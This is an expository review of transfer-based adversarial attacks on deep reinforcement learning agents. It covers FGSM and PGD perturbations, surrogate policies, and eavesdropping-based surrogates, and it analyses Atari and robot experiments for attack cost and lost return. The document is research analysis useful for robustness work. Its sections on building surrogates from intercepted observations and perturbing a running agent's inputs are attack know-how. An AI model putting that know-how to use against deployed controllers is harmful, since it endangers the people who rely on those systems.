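# Transfer-based adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies: what they cost and how much damage they do

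## How a perturbation computed on one policy can fool another

A deep reinforcement learning agent is a neural network that has learned from numerical rewards how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a driving simulator. As with image classifiers, a small, deliberately chosen change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, can change the network's output. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the perturbation directly. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker does not have the weights, so they train or copy a stand-in network (the surrogate policy), compute the perturbation on it, and add that perturbation to the input of the agent under attack (the target policy). The perturbation transfers if it also changes the target's behaviour.

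How much such an attack matters depends on the resources it requires and how badly the agent performs under it. Published figures for both are easy to misread because many come from perturbations computed on an exact copy of the target policy.

### Policies and return

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the latest screens of a game or the joint angles of a robot. Its policy maps the observation to an action, or to a probability for each available action. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Training usually maximises a discounted total, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. Experiments often report the plain sum instead, as *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) does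 for its attacks on agents playing Atari games.

A handful of training algorithms recur in this literature:

- DQN (deep Q-network) learns a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the discounted return from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) learns action probabilities together with an estimate of how good each state is, while several copies of the agent gather experience in parallel. A2C is the synchronous version.
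- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) learns action probabilities and limits how far each update may move them.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) restrains its updates more simply, by clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions such as a steering angle: one network outputs the action and a Q-value network scores it.

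Two policies that play the same game equally well may work differently inside. Huang and colleagues point out that the training algorithm, and even the random initial weights, affect which states a policy visits during training, so two networks could learn to extract quite different features from the screen. A perturbation computed on one policy is therefore not guaranteed to fool another.

### How large a perturbation may be

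The perturbation η is a list with one change per input value, where the inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The max norm of η, which is the largest absolute change in the list, is usually limited to a perturbation bound ε. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so a perturbation with ε = 0.001 disappears when the image is saved in that format.

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Limiting either one restricts the total change but lets single inputs move much further than ε. To make the three norms comparable, Huang and colleagues set each limit to the value that norm takes when a max-norm attack moves every input by ε. With d inputs, the limit is ε√d for the L2 norm and εd for the L1 norm. Their agents receive four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, so at ε = 0.001 the L1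 limit is about 28, which is enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white.

### One gradient or many

The cheapest standard attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers. It starts from the loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how far the output of a network with weights θ on input x lies from the label y. The gradient of J with respect to the input tells the attacker which way to push each value to make the loss grow, and the attack pushes every value that way by the full allowance:

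η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Unlike a classifier's test image, an agent's screen has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues use the policy's preferred action as y, assuming that the policy plays well. J is then minus the logarithm of that action's probability, so raising J makes the action less likely. DQN needs one more step because it outputs a single chosen action, which a tiny change in the input almost never alters, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. They turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, e^Q(a) divided by the sum of e^Q over all actions, and differentiate those. They use the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the running agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

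For the L2 norm, the same reasoning gives η = ε√d · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂, a step along the gradient itself. For the L1 norm, the attacker concentrates the allowed perturbation on the inputs with the largest gradients.

FGSM trusts a single gradient over the whole distance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

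xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where Π moves the result back to within ε of the original input. The momentum variant keeps a running direction gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁, with μ a decay factor, and steps along the sign of gₜ₊₁.

Adding momentum to an iterative attack is meant to help its perturbations transfer to other networks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) argues that plain iteration "overfits" one network by climbing into local peaks peculiar to it. In its tests on image classifiers, perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled that network 72.3% of the time with one step and 100% with plain iteration. On Inception v4, the same perturbations succeeded 28.2% of the time with one step and 22.8% with plain iteration. Momentum kept the 100% rate on v3 and raised the rate on v4 to 48.8%. However, plain iteration transferred slightly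 better than one step in the opposite direction, from v4 to v3 (35.8% against 32.7%).

### What the attacker needs, and when the computing happens

A white-box attacker has the target's weights and computes the gradient from them. A query-based attacker lacks the weights but can submit chosen inputs to the target and estimate the gradient from its outputs. A transfer attacker computes the gradient on the surrogate.

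A transfer attack may still query the target, since the attacker can use the target's outputs to build the surrogate. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, the attacker records observations together with the target's Q-values and trains a surrogate to reproduce those values. By contrast, the attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses prerecorded demonstrations of safe behaviour and sends the target no queries, either while learning the attack's models or while searching for a perturbation. A reader therefore can't infer much from the word "black-box" alone about what an attacker had to obtain.

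An attacker's offline work is everything done before the attack, mainly training a surrogate. Online work is the computation for each input while the agent is running. In a game at 60 frames a second, this must finish within about 17 milliseconds. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) give rough figures for the computation per input in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, but warn that these depend heavily on the settings. A forward pass runs the network once, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

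| Attack | Offline | Online, per input |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none with the target's weights; otherwise a surrogate | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Momentum variant of FGSM | the same | tens of passes |
| PGD | the same | tens to hundreds of passes |
| Gradient estimated by queries | none | hundreds to thousands of queries |
| Network trained to output perturbations | training against the target | 1 forward pass |

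A universal perturbation, computed once and added to every input, takes the shift to offline work furthest: online it needs only an addition.

Gradient attacks need the same online computation on a different surrogate as on a copy of the target if the two networks are the same size, because the passes run through a network of that size. Timings measured on an exact copy are therefore still good evidence of how long a transfer attack with a fixed number of steps takes, but the fall in return measured on that copy is not good evidence of how much damage a transfer attack does, as a small calculation shows.

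### A linear example

Suppose an observation has four input values and the target chooses between two actions. It takes the best action as long as the gap between that action's score and the other's is positive. The weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4) give the change in this gap per unit increase in each input.

A white-box attacker moves each input against the sign of its weight, lowering the first, third and fourth inputs and raising the second. At ε = 0.1, the preference falls by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.14. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact on a linear model like this one, so no other perturbation within the bound lowers the preference more.

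The transfer attacker has only a surrogate, with weights (0.4, −0.1, −0.3, 0.6), and so lowers the first and fourth inputs and raises the second and third. On the target, these changes shift the preference by −0.05, −0.03, +0.02 and −0.04, a total fall of 0.10. This is 0.04 less than the fall from an attack computed on the target itself. The difference comes entirely from the third input, where the two models' weights have opposite signs, so the attacker raises the preference by 0.02 instead of lowering it by 0.02.

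Suppose the target's preference is 0.12 before the attack. The white-box perturbation lowers it to −0.02, which changes the action, but the transferred one lowers it only to +0.02, which does not. To change the action, the white-box attacker needs ε just above 0.12 / 1.4, or about 0.086, while the transfer attacker needs ε above 0.12 / 1.0 = 0.12, a bound 40% larger. The attacker cannot learn from the surrogate that a larger ε is needed, because the surrogate's own preference falls by 0.14 at ε = 0.1, just as the target's does under the white-box attack.

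How much of an attack's effect transfers depends on the norm. With the matching L2 budget of 0.2, the white-box attack cuts the preference by 0.147 and the transferred one by 0.104, nearly the same ratio as before. With an L1 budget of 0.4, the white-box attacker puts the whole budget on the first input and cuts the preference by 0.20. The transfer attacker puts it on the fourth, where the surrogate's weight is largest, and cuts the preference by 0.16 if that input can change by the full 0.4. These ratios depend on the weights. Random noise is a poor substitute for these attacks, because only one of the sixteen ways to push four inputs up or down by 0.1 overcomes a preference of 0.12.

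The example above needs a large ε because it has only four inputs. Real observations have thousands, so small changes to each input can add up to a large total shift. Goodfellow and colleagues give this shift as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average weight size. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the shift is about 28 times the average weight size, compared with 0.4 times in the example, where m = 0.35.

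### How far the example carries over to real networks

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the general version. If the loss is roughly linear near the input, a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss by the dot product of the perturbation and the target's gradient. For the L2 norm, this increase equals the white-box increase multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, which is 0.71 in the example. A target with large input gradients is also easier to harm, whatever the surrogate. Attacks transfer less well from a surrogate whose loss changes a lot from one training set to the next, so simpler surrogates tend to work better. The paper tests this on classifiers, including digit recognisers where the target and surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images and the attacker made no queries. The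 derivation isn't specific to classification, but it doesn't cover what happens after the first wrong action.

The linear assumption behind FGSM is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues justify the method by saying that deep networks are often linear over surprisingly large regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM-perturbed version do not lie in the same linear region, and that the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works well, so the gradient's signs can evidently remain useful without exact linearity, but a trained policy should not be expected to match the neat proportions of the example.

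A white-box attack is usually stronger than a transferred one, but not always. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image classifier on FGSM examples to harden it. The hardened network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples computed on itself and 19.6% of those computed on the original network. The original network followed the usual pattern, misclassifying 89.4% of examples computed on itself and 40.9% of those computed on the hardened network. FGSM's single gradient step only approximates the worst perturbation, and another network's gradient can happen to give a more damaging one.

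The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attacks made for A2C policies still markedly reduced the return of agents trained with other algorithms, though the attacker had to perturb more often.

### Changed actions and lost return

Experimenters measure the damage by the share of actions that change or by the return lost over an episode. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) counts a transfer as successful if the perturbed input makes the original policy pick a different action, and *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) also scores transfer input by input. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues hold that only lost return properly measures success against an agent, since a wrong class is a failure for a classifier but a different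 action may not reduce an agent's return.

In their Pong example, a perturbation at step 84 of an episode, when the ball was near the paddle, changed the action from up to down and the agent missed the ball. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward. They therefore perturbed only when the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions exceeded a threshold. Across five Atari games, with perturbations computed on the target's own network, this rule reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking at every step did, with a quarter of the attacks. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, similarly found that perturbing a fraction of frames chosen using the policy's value function did more harm than perturbing about as many frames without that guidance.

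Q-values make the relation between the two measures precise. If they are correct, the gap between the best action and another is the discounted return that the agent loses by taking the other action once and playing perfectly afterwards. Under repeated attack, the expected loss is the discounted sum of these gaps over the states the agent visits. A thousand changed actions with gaps near zero therefore reduce the return by almost nothing. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to training agents to resist attack, using a penalty that gives little weight to a switch between actions of nearly equal Q-value. Small gaps are also the easiest to overturn, as the linear example showed, so an attack with a tight bound will tend to change the decisions that matter least. A weak transferred attack could therefore change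 many actions while lowering the score only slightly.

The share of changed actions can also understate the damage. In reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary classification, perturbations compound along a trajectory, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. One changed action can put a car on the verge of the road, and the episode can then be lost even if every later action is the one the unperturbed policy would have chosen. With continuous actions, the share of changed actions means little, because almost any perturbation alters the steering angle slightly, and whether that matters can be judged only from the drive itself.

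## Surrogates trained in the same game: the Atari experiments of 2017

An attacker who can run the game the target was trained on can train their own agent and use it as the surrogate. Two experiments from 2017 tested whether perturbations computed on one such agent work on another. Huang and colleagues measured the fall in return in four Atari games. Behzadan and Munir, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, counted how many individual perturbations also affected a second network.

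### Three degrees of knowledge

The four games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, Huang and colleagues trained five policies with DQN, five with TRPO and five with A3C, starting each from different random weights. They kept the policies that scored within 80% of the best over the last ten training iterations, up to a maximum of three per game and algorithm. They then attacked each of these with FGSM perturbations from three kinds of network:

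| Network used to compute the perturbation | What the attacker does not know | Most pairs per game and target algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | nothing | 3 |
| Another policy trained with the same algorithm | the target's initial and final weights | 6 |
| A policy trained with a different algorithm | the weights, the algorithm and its settings | 18 |

Each result is the target's average return over ten episodes. In Seaquest, only one A3C policy was good enough to keep, so there was no second one to act as its surrogate.

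The last condition still makes things easier for the attacker, because all three algorithms trained the same network design, with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units, and all the policies received the same four frames. An attacker who knew nothing about the target might well choose a different design or prepare the screen differently. The experiment therefore tests transfer across algorithms and starting weights, but not across architectures.

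In both transfer conditions, the attacker never queries the target policy. The surrogate supplies both the gradient and the top-ranked action that FGSM tries to make less likely. If the target ranks a different action first on a given screen, the perturbation may make less likely an action that the target was not going to take.

### What happened to the returns

Perturbations did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target. Those computed on the target's own weights lowered its return most, followed by those from a policy trained with the same algorithm, then those from a policy trained with a different one. But in most games even a surrogate trained with a different algorithm cut the return significantly, especially at larger ε. This fits the linear example, where a larger bound made up for the mismatch between the two models' weights. Huang and colleagues plot return against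 ε but don't quantify the gaps between conditions, so the order of the conditions is better established than the size of the differences.

The only figure they give for the damage is for white-box attacks, where a max-norm perturbation with ε = 0.001 lowered the return by 50% or more in many cases. Even together with the transfer result, this does not show that a black-box attacker can halve an agent's score with changes this small, which would be lost in an 8-bit image.

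Even as a white-box result, the percentage is hard to interpret in Pong, where the return is the agent's points minus its opponent's and runs from −21 to +21. If an agent normally wins by 20 points, halving its return leaves +10, still a comfortable win, while moving it halfway to the worst possible score leaves −0.5, roughly a draw.

In the white-box comparison, DQN policies were more vulnerable than TRPO and A3C policies, particularly to max-norm perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The algorithm may not be the only reason, because the policies were also trained differently. Each TRPO and A3C policy was trained for 200 million steps on a machine with many processor cores. The DQN policies were trained for two days on a different type of machine, and Huang and colleagues don't report the total number of steps. If the DQN policies saw much less of the game, that could have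 made them easier to fool.

### Why L1 perturbations were an exception

With an L1 limit, which lets the attacker change a few pixels by large amounts, perturbations computed on a surrogate trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as those computed on the target itself for most combinations of game and algorithm. Huang and colleagues do not explain this, but their Pong example suggests a reason. In that example, an L1 perturbation computed on the target added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Any agent that plays Pong well has to follow the ball, so a false one could mislead it regardless of how it was trained. A max-norm perturbation makes tiny changes all over the screen, and its effect probably depends more on the details of one network's weights.

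The result may also be a floor effect. L1 perturbations lowered the return more than the other two kinds at the same ε. Once an agent is losing almost every point, its return can hardly fall further, so a weaker, transferred perturbation can end at nearly the same score as a stronger white-box one. Comparing the attacks at values of ε small enough to leave the white-box target some of its score would help distinguish the two explanations.

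The L1 attack is also easier to see, so an attacker who uses it to make up for a poor surrogate is more likely to be noticed.

### A second network trained on the same experience

Behzadan and Munir attacked a DQN while it was learning Pong, which had three actions (up, down and stand still). A DQN stores its past observations, actions and rewards in an experience memory and trains on random samples from it. At intervals during training, the experimenters drew 100 observations from this memory and perturbed each to make the network choose a different action, picked at random.

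The experiments used FGSM and JSMA (the Jacobian saliency map algorithm), which calculates how strongly each pixel influences each output and changes the pixels that do most to favour the desired action. JSMA succeeded every time on the network used to compute the perturbations. FGSM's success rate fell by about one percent for every 100,000 further observations in training.

They then trained another Q-network of similar design on the same experience memory. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected this second network. The perturbations therefore transferred between policies with different weights, but this was an easy case. The main reason to doubt transfer between agents is that they see different states while learning, and training both networks on one memory removes that reason. The 100 test observations came from the same memory, so neither network faced unfamiliar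 screens. The remaining differences were the starting weights and the randomness of training.

An attacker would find these conditions hard to reproduce, because they would need a record of what the target saw, did and was rewarded for throughout its training. A surrogate trained separately in the same game learns from its own experience instead. The 70% figure is therefore better treated as what a very well-informed attacker might achieve.

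It is also weak evidence of damage, because it counts affected outputs rather than points lost. The networks came from various stages of training, and a half-trained network may have only small gaps between its Q-values, so their ranking is easy to change. With 100 observations, a rate of 70% has a sampling error of about ±9 percentage points.

Behzadan and Munir did measure reward in a separate attack during training. They computed JSMA perturbations on a replica of the learning DQN, and these soon pushed the DQN's reward below that of an undisturbed agent.

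### What the surrogate cost

The attacker does nearly all of the work before the attack, by training a surrogate policy. Huang and colleagues trained each of their policies on an Amazon cloud machine, which took 1.5 to 2 days for TRPO or A3C and two days for DQN. At that rate, all 60 policies took roughly 100 to 120 machine-days, though an attacker needs only one good surrogate.

Training a good surrogate may take several attempts, since only one A3C policy qualified in Seaquest. Five attempts with A3C would take 7.5 to 10 machine-days, or at most two days on five machines at once. Huang and colleagues discarded the weaker policies without testing them as surrogates, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra attempts are worthwhile.

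Training in the smaller Pong experiment took about 16 hours to reach an average win rate of 51% against a simple computer opponent. Behzadan and Munir report averages above 80% after two weeks. So the time needed to train a surrogate depends heavily on how well it has to play.

These times assume a simulator that runs much faster than the game's normal speed. The Atari agents repeat each action for four frames, which makes 15 decisions a second at normal speed. If each of the 200 million training steps is one decision, a surrogate plays for the equivalent of about 154 days without a break. This is feasible with an emulator and many copies of the game running in parallel, but not for someone who can only train the surrogate on a physical machine in real time.

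Access to the training environment may be the harder requirement. Pan, Cao and colleagues object in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization* that attackers sometimes cannot get it. Anyone can obtain an Atari emulator, but outsiders may be unable to obtain a company's simulator for its own robot. An attacker without the environment has to build a surrogate from something else, such as the target's responses to queries, a method that *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces to attacks on classifiers.

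An attacker who has the environment also has the reward function, which the surrogate is trained to maximize. Pan and colleagues tested how much this matters on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They trained an attack network against several surrogate policies and then used it on policies it had not been trained against. The attack was generally less effective when the target had been trained with an unfamiliar reward function than when the robot's dynamics, its action space or the structure of the policy network was unfamiliar. Their attack differs from FGSM, but the result suggests that attacks built on a surrogate trained with the wrong reward function would transfer poorly even if the simulator were right.

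Once the attacker has a surrogate, FGSM needs one gradient per input, and the same surrogate works against any number of agents trained on that game. The attacker must still be able to alter the target agent's input while the agent is running. FGSM perturbs the whole stack of four frames, so a frame that stays in the stack for several decisions can carry a different perturbation each time. An attacker who could only change the image on the screen would have less freedom.

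### How much weight the results can bear

The experiment by Huang and colleagues covers many combinations but few policies. The 18 pairs in a cross-algorithm comparison come from only three targets and six surrogates, so one unusually fragile target would affect a third of them. The policies are also all feed-forward, so they choose each action from the current four frames alone. A recurrent network carries a memory from step to step, and a perturbation could persist in that memory or be outweighed by the information already there. The experiment doesn't indicate which is more likely. It also doesn't compare the transferred perturbations with random noise of the same size, so some of the lost return might have nothing to do with the surrogate.

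Later experiments with a random baseline suggest that the surrogate does contribute to the damage. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tests policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, without any reward, on three robot manipulation tasks (Lift, Can and Square). Each attack adds a universal perturbation computed on a separate policy. Surrogates trained with the target's own algorithm generally did the most damage, as in the Atari games. Surrogates trained with a different algorithm did more damage than random perturbations in most cases, and the difference was clearer on harder tasks. One algorithm performed so poorly on Can and Square before any attack that the transferred perturbations could lower its performance only slightly. The same problem makes the L1 result hard to interpret.

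*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) finds a similar pattern among agents trained with PPO. Perturbations computed on other agents did less harm than white-box ones but consistently more than random changes. Random changes alone lowered rewards considerably, but this attack alters the state of the environment itself, so the effect of random pixel noise in Atari may differ in size.

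### Whether the algorithm matters

Fan and Hao (2022) repeated the cross-algorithm test with attacks on selected frames. Besides the A2C result mentioned earlier, the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that their attacks designed for DQN stayed substantially effective against A2C and PPO policies in strategy games. This supports the 2017 finding that attacks transfer between algorithms, but the survey gives no figures for how much effectiveness they lose.

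*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) tests transfer between different neural network architectures, which the Atari experiment did not. The attacker tries to make intrusion detectors trained by reinforcement learning classify malicious traffic as harmless. Universal perturbations computed on one detector also worked on detectors with other architectures, at ε = 0.15. That bound is 150 times the one in the white-box Atari result, and a detector that sorts traffic is more like a classifier than a game-playing agent.

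*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) gives the strongest reason for caution about a general ranking. It compares policies trained with different algorithms for the same simulated robot, counting how many of the adversarial states found on one policy are also adversarial for another. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, 98% of the states found on the PPO policy transferred to the A2C policy, but only 13% of those found on the A2C policy transferred to PPO. Of the states found on the TRPO policy, 97% transferred to A2C and 23% to PPO.

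The surrogate came from a different algorithm in all four cases, yet the rates range from 13% to 98%. Most of the variation depends on the target, since the A2C policy was easy to fool and the PPO policy was not. This agrees with what Demontis and colleagues derived for classifiers, where some targets are easier to harm whatever the surrogate. These results do not show that A2C is fragile in general, because an A2C policy with different starting weights might behave differently. The rates also count adversarial states, not lost return.

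Sometimes the choice of surrogate matters more. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests agents from the Dreamer family, which choose actions using a learned model of their environment, on a simulated arm-reaching task. Perturbations computed with a many-step momentum attack on one agent, Dreamer-InfoNCE, produced a "transfer drop" of 0.76 to 0.77 on the other agents, compared with 0.55 to 0.56 for perturbations computed on the standard Dreamer. Transfer drop is one minus the fraction of the maximum score of 1,000 that the target agent earned, averaged over ε from 0 to 0.16. It includes points the target would have missed without an attack, so a drop of 0.55 does not mean that the attack removed 55% of the return. The two surrogates can still be compared, because each had almost the same effect on every target.

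An attacker who cannot try perturbations on the target cannot directly tell which surrogate will work best. They can train several and either combine them or guess which one to use, but each surrogate requires another full training run before the attack.

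## Surrogates built by watching or copying the target

The attackers in the 2017 experiments had access to the game itself. An outsider who intercepts a vehicle's camera feed usually has no simulator for that vehicle, but may be able to watch it drive for weeks. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) tested whether watching is enough to build a surrogate. Their example is a vehicle that sends its images over a wireless network to a server, where the trained agent picks each action and returns it over a separate channel. An eavesdropper might be able to read only one channel if the other is encrypted.

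### What an eavesdropper can read

The attacker can read and alter every observation but cannot run the environment, and so cannot train an agent of their own. Four threat models differ in what else the attacker can read:

| Threat model | The attacker reads | Surrogate models can predict |
|---|---|---|
| S | observations | the next frame |
| SR | observations and rewards | the next frame or the value of a state |
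| SA | observations and actions | the next frame or the target's action |
| SRA | observations, rewards and actions | any of the three |

Under S, the attacker cannot tell winning from losing and does not know how many actions the agent has.

All the surrogate models learn from recordings of the target playing. The frame predictor takes the current observation and predicts the next frame. It never receives the target's actions, but their effects are visible on the screen. If the paddle in Breakout moves left between two frames, the agent chose left. To predict the paddle's next position, the model has to learn roughly what the target will do. In Seaquest, the fish also move, regardless of what the agent does, so part of what the model learns there is unrelated to the policy.

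The value predictor estimates the discounted reward still to come if the target goes on playing. The attacker can compute the correct answers only once an episode is over, by adding up the rewards that followed each state. The action predictor classifies each observation by the action the target took, which makes it the most direct copy of the policy. (An attacker who can also read the target's Q-values, as in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has more to copy than the chosen action.)

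To run FGSM on the action predictor, Inkawhich and colleagues use its top-ranked action as the label, as in the 2017 Atari experiment. For the other two models, they use the model's own output plus a small constant, because a loss that compares an output with itself is zero and has no gradient. If the constant is positive, the attack raises the loss by lowering the predicted value of the state or, for the frame predictor, by darkening the predicted next frame.

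### Why different models can have similar gradients

It is not obvious that a perturbation meant to darken a predicted frame should make an agent move its paddle the wrong way. But the gradient of a loss with respect to the input has one entry per input value, whatever the model outputs. A value predictor outputs one number and a frame predictor outputs 7,056 pixels, yet both give a gradient with 28,224 entries on a stack of four frames, as the target does. Inkawhich and colleagues write the attacker's aim as making this average over N inputs small:

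(1/N) Σ ‖ ∇ₓ J_M(xᵢ, yᵢ) − c · ∇ₓ J_T(xᵢ, zᵢ) ‖

J_M is the surrogate model's loss, J_T is the target's, and yᵢ and zᵢ are their respective labels. The constant c allows the two gradients to differ in size, which doesn't affect FGSM because it uses only the gradient's signs, or only its direction under an L2 limit. The attacker cannot minimise this expression directly because it contains the target's gradient. They can only choose a prediction task that seems to require the same features of the screen and hope that the gradients are similar.

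Suppose, as a simple case, that in Pong both models depend on the screen only through φ(x), the height of the ball relative to the paddle. By the chain rule, the surrogate's gradient is J_M′(φ) · ∇φ and the target's is J_T′(φ) · ∇φ. Both are multiples of the same vector, so they lie along the same line even though one model predicts frames and the other chooses actions. If one loss rises with φ while the other falls, the gradients point in opposite directions and the perturbation would strengthen the target's choice. Real networks use many features and weight them differently, so their gradients only partly align. When the losses are roughly linear, the cosine that Demontis and colleagues derived gives the fraction of the attack's effect that carries over to the target.

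The direct evidence for similar gradients comes from maps of which parts of a Seaquest screen matter to each model. The action predictor's map looked most like the target's. The value predictor depended less on the agent's own submarine and more on the objects around it that might bring rewards, while the frame predictor depended on anything that moved. Inkawhich and colleagues compared these maps by eye and did not measure the angle between the gradients, so the drop in the agents' scores under attack is stronger evidence.

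### How much watching it takes

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They perturbed every observation with one-step attacks and the momentum many-step attack, under both max-norm and L2 limits. They tried five values of ε in each game and averaged the return over ten episodes. Their illustration of a max-norm perturbation uses ε = 0.03, or about eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. That is 30 times the bound in Huang and colleagues' 2017 white-box result.

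Each surrogate model was trained on a buffer of 100,000 labelled observations for 30 epochs in batches of 64, then on a newly recorded buffer, and so on until it reached 2.5 million training iterations. If one iteration is one batch, a buffer lasts about 47,000 iterations, so each model needs about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million observations. An Atari agent making 15 decisions a second would produce that many in about four days. This is far less than the 154 days of play behind some of the 2017 surrogates, but an eavesdropper cannot speed up the game and would have to wait the full four days.

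Inkawhich and colleagues made the action predictor smaller than the target network so that the attacker would not benefit from knowing its architecture.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, used only 500 recorded episodes per game to train a model that predicts the target's next action from its recent observations and actions. On play it had not seen, the model predicted a DQN agent's next action correctly 97% of the time in Pong, 86% in Space Invaders and 93% in CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. A second version predicted the next ten actions with 82% to 97% accuracy. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good attack, because the surrogate's gradients may still differ from the target's.

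### Random noise as a rival explanation

Before testing any surrogate, Inkawhich and colleagues added small uniform random noise to the screens, and the agents' scores fell significantly. They suspect the agents had overfitted to Atari frames, which have none of the noise or changing light of real photographs. An attack on such an agent shows little about transfer, since any disturbance of the same size might have done as much damage. They therefore trained new agents with random noise on their inputs and used only these as targets. The new agents withstood noise better and played about as well on clean screens.

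On these noise-trained agents, perturbations from the action predictor lowered the return about as much as those from a surrogate policy trained in the environment, in all four games. The value predictor generally needed a larger ε to have the same effect. The frame predictor was generally less effective than the action predictor and the surrogate policy, but roughly matched them in Breakout. Inkawhich and colleagues plot the returns as curves and do not quantify the gaps.

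The action predictor may succeed because it learns from the target itself, so it can pick up patterns of behavior that another agent would not share. A policy trained separately in the same environment may use the screen differently from the target. Access to the environment therefore seems to matter less than the 2017 experiments might suggest, provided that the attacker can see the target's actions.

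The proposed explanation for Breakout is that the next frame depends almost entirely on the current one and the agent's action. In Pong, a model also has to predict how the opponent's paddle will move, and in Seaquest, how the fish will move. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one game out of four, and Breakout differs from the others in other ways too.

Zhao and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion when they compared FGSM and PGD perturbations, computed on their action predictor, with Gaussian noise of the same L2 norm. In CartPole, the gradient attacks changed the target's action more often than the noise did, whether the target had been trained with DQN, A2C or Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. But all three kinds of perturbation lowered scores by about the same amount in CartPole and in the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders. An L2 norm of 0.8 was enough to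 make the agent fail in Pong, while Space Invaders required at least 4.0. Spread evenly over one 84 × 84 frame, these norms correspond to changes of about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel.

They conclude that earlier work should also have used random noise as a baseline, and that the earlier attacks hardly outperformed it. The first point is sound, but the second goes further than their experiments support, partly because their attack was weaker than most. It perturbed only the newest frame in the agent's stack, whereas the 2017 Atari attack perturbed all four. Their targets also had no special training against noise. If such agents are as fragile as Inkawhich and colleagues found, noise alone may remove most of the score that an attack could, which is the same floor effect that makes the 2017 L1 result hard to interpret. The noise-trained agents avoided that problem, and transferred perturbations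 still lowered their scores.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their attack became less effective as an episode went on. They attribute this to the surrogate being trained only on examples of the target playing well, which don't show what the target does once the attack pushes the game into states it would normally avoid. A surrogate policy trained by trial and error will at least have reached such states through its own mistakes. If they are right, any surrogate built purely by watching will be least accurate once the attack starts to work.

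They did find one attack that worked with the surrogate but not with noise, which was to perturb a single observation so that the agent's action changed a chosen number of steps later. Perturbations computed on a model of a DQN agent worked on A2C and Rainbow agents. However, the main results use ε = 0.3, and the attack succeeded reliably in every game only with ε above 0.7, which is enough to turn a black pixel most of the way to white. The changed action often did little harm to the agent's score.

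### Momentum did not help

The momentum attack was no stronger than the one-step attack, and Inkawhich and colleagues call its performance "unimpressive" by comparison. They had expected it to be stronger, as Dong and colleagues had found with image classifiers.

Their explanation is overfitting to the surrogate, which momentum is meant to reduce. They argue that overfitting should be worse for the surrogate models, whose losses differ so much from the target's. Surrogate policies trained in the environment have the same loss as the target, but each agent gathers its own experience while learning, so two agents may end up more different than two classifiers trained on the same images.

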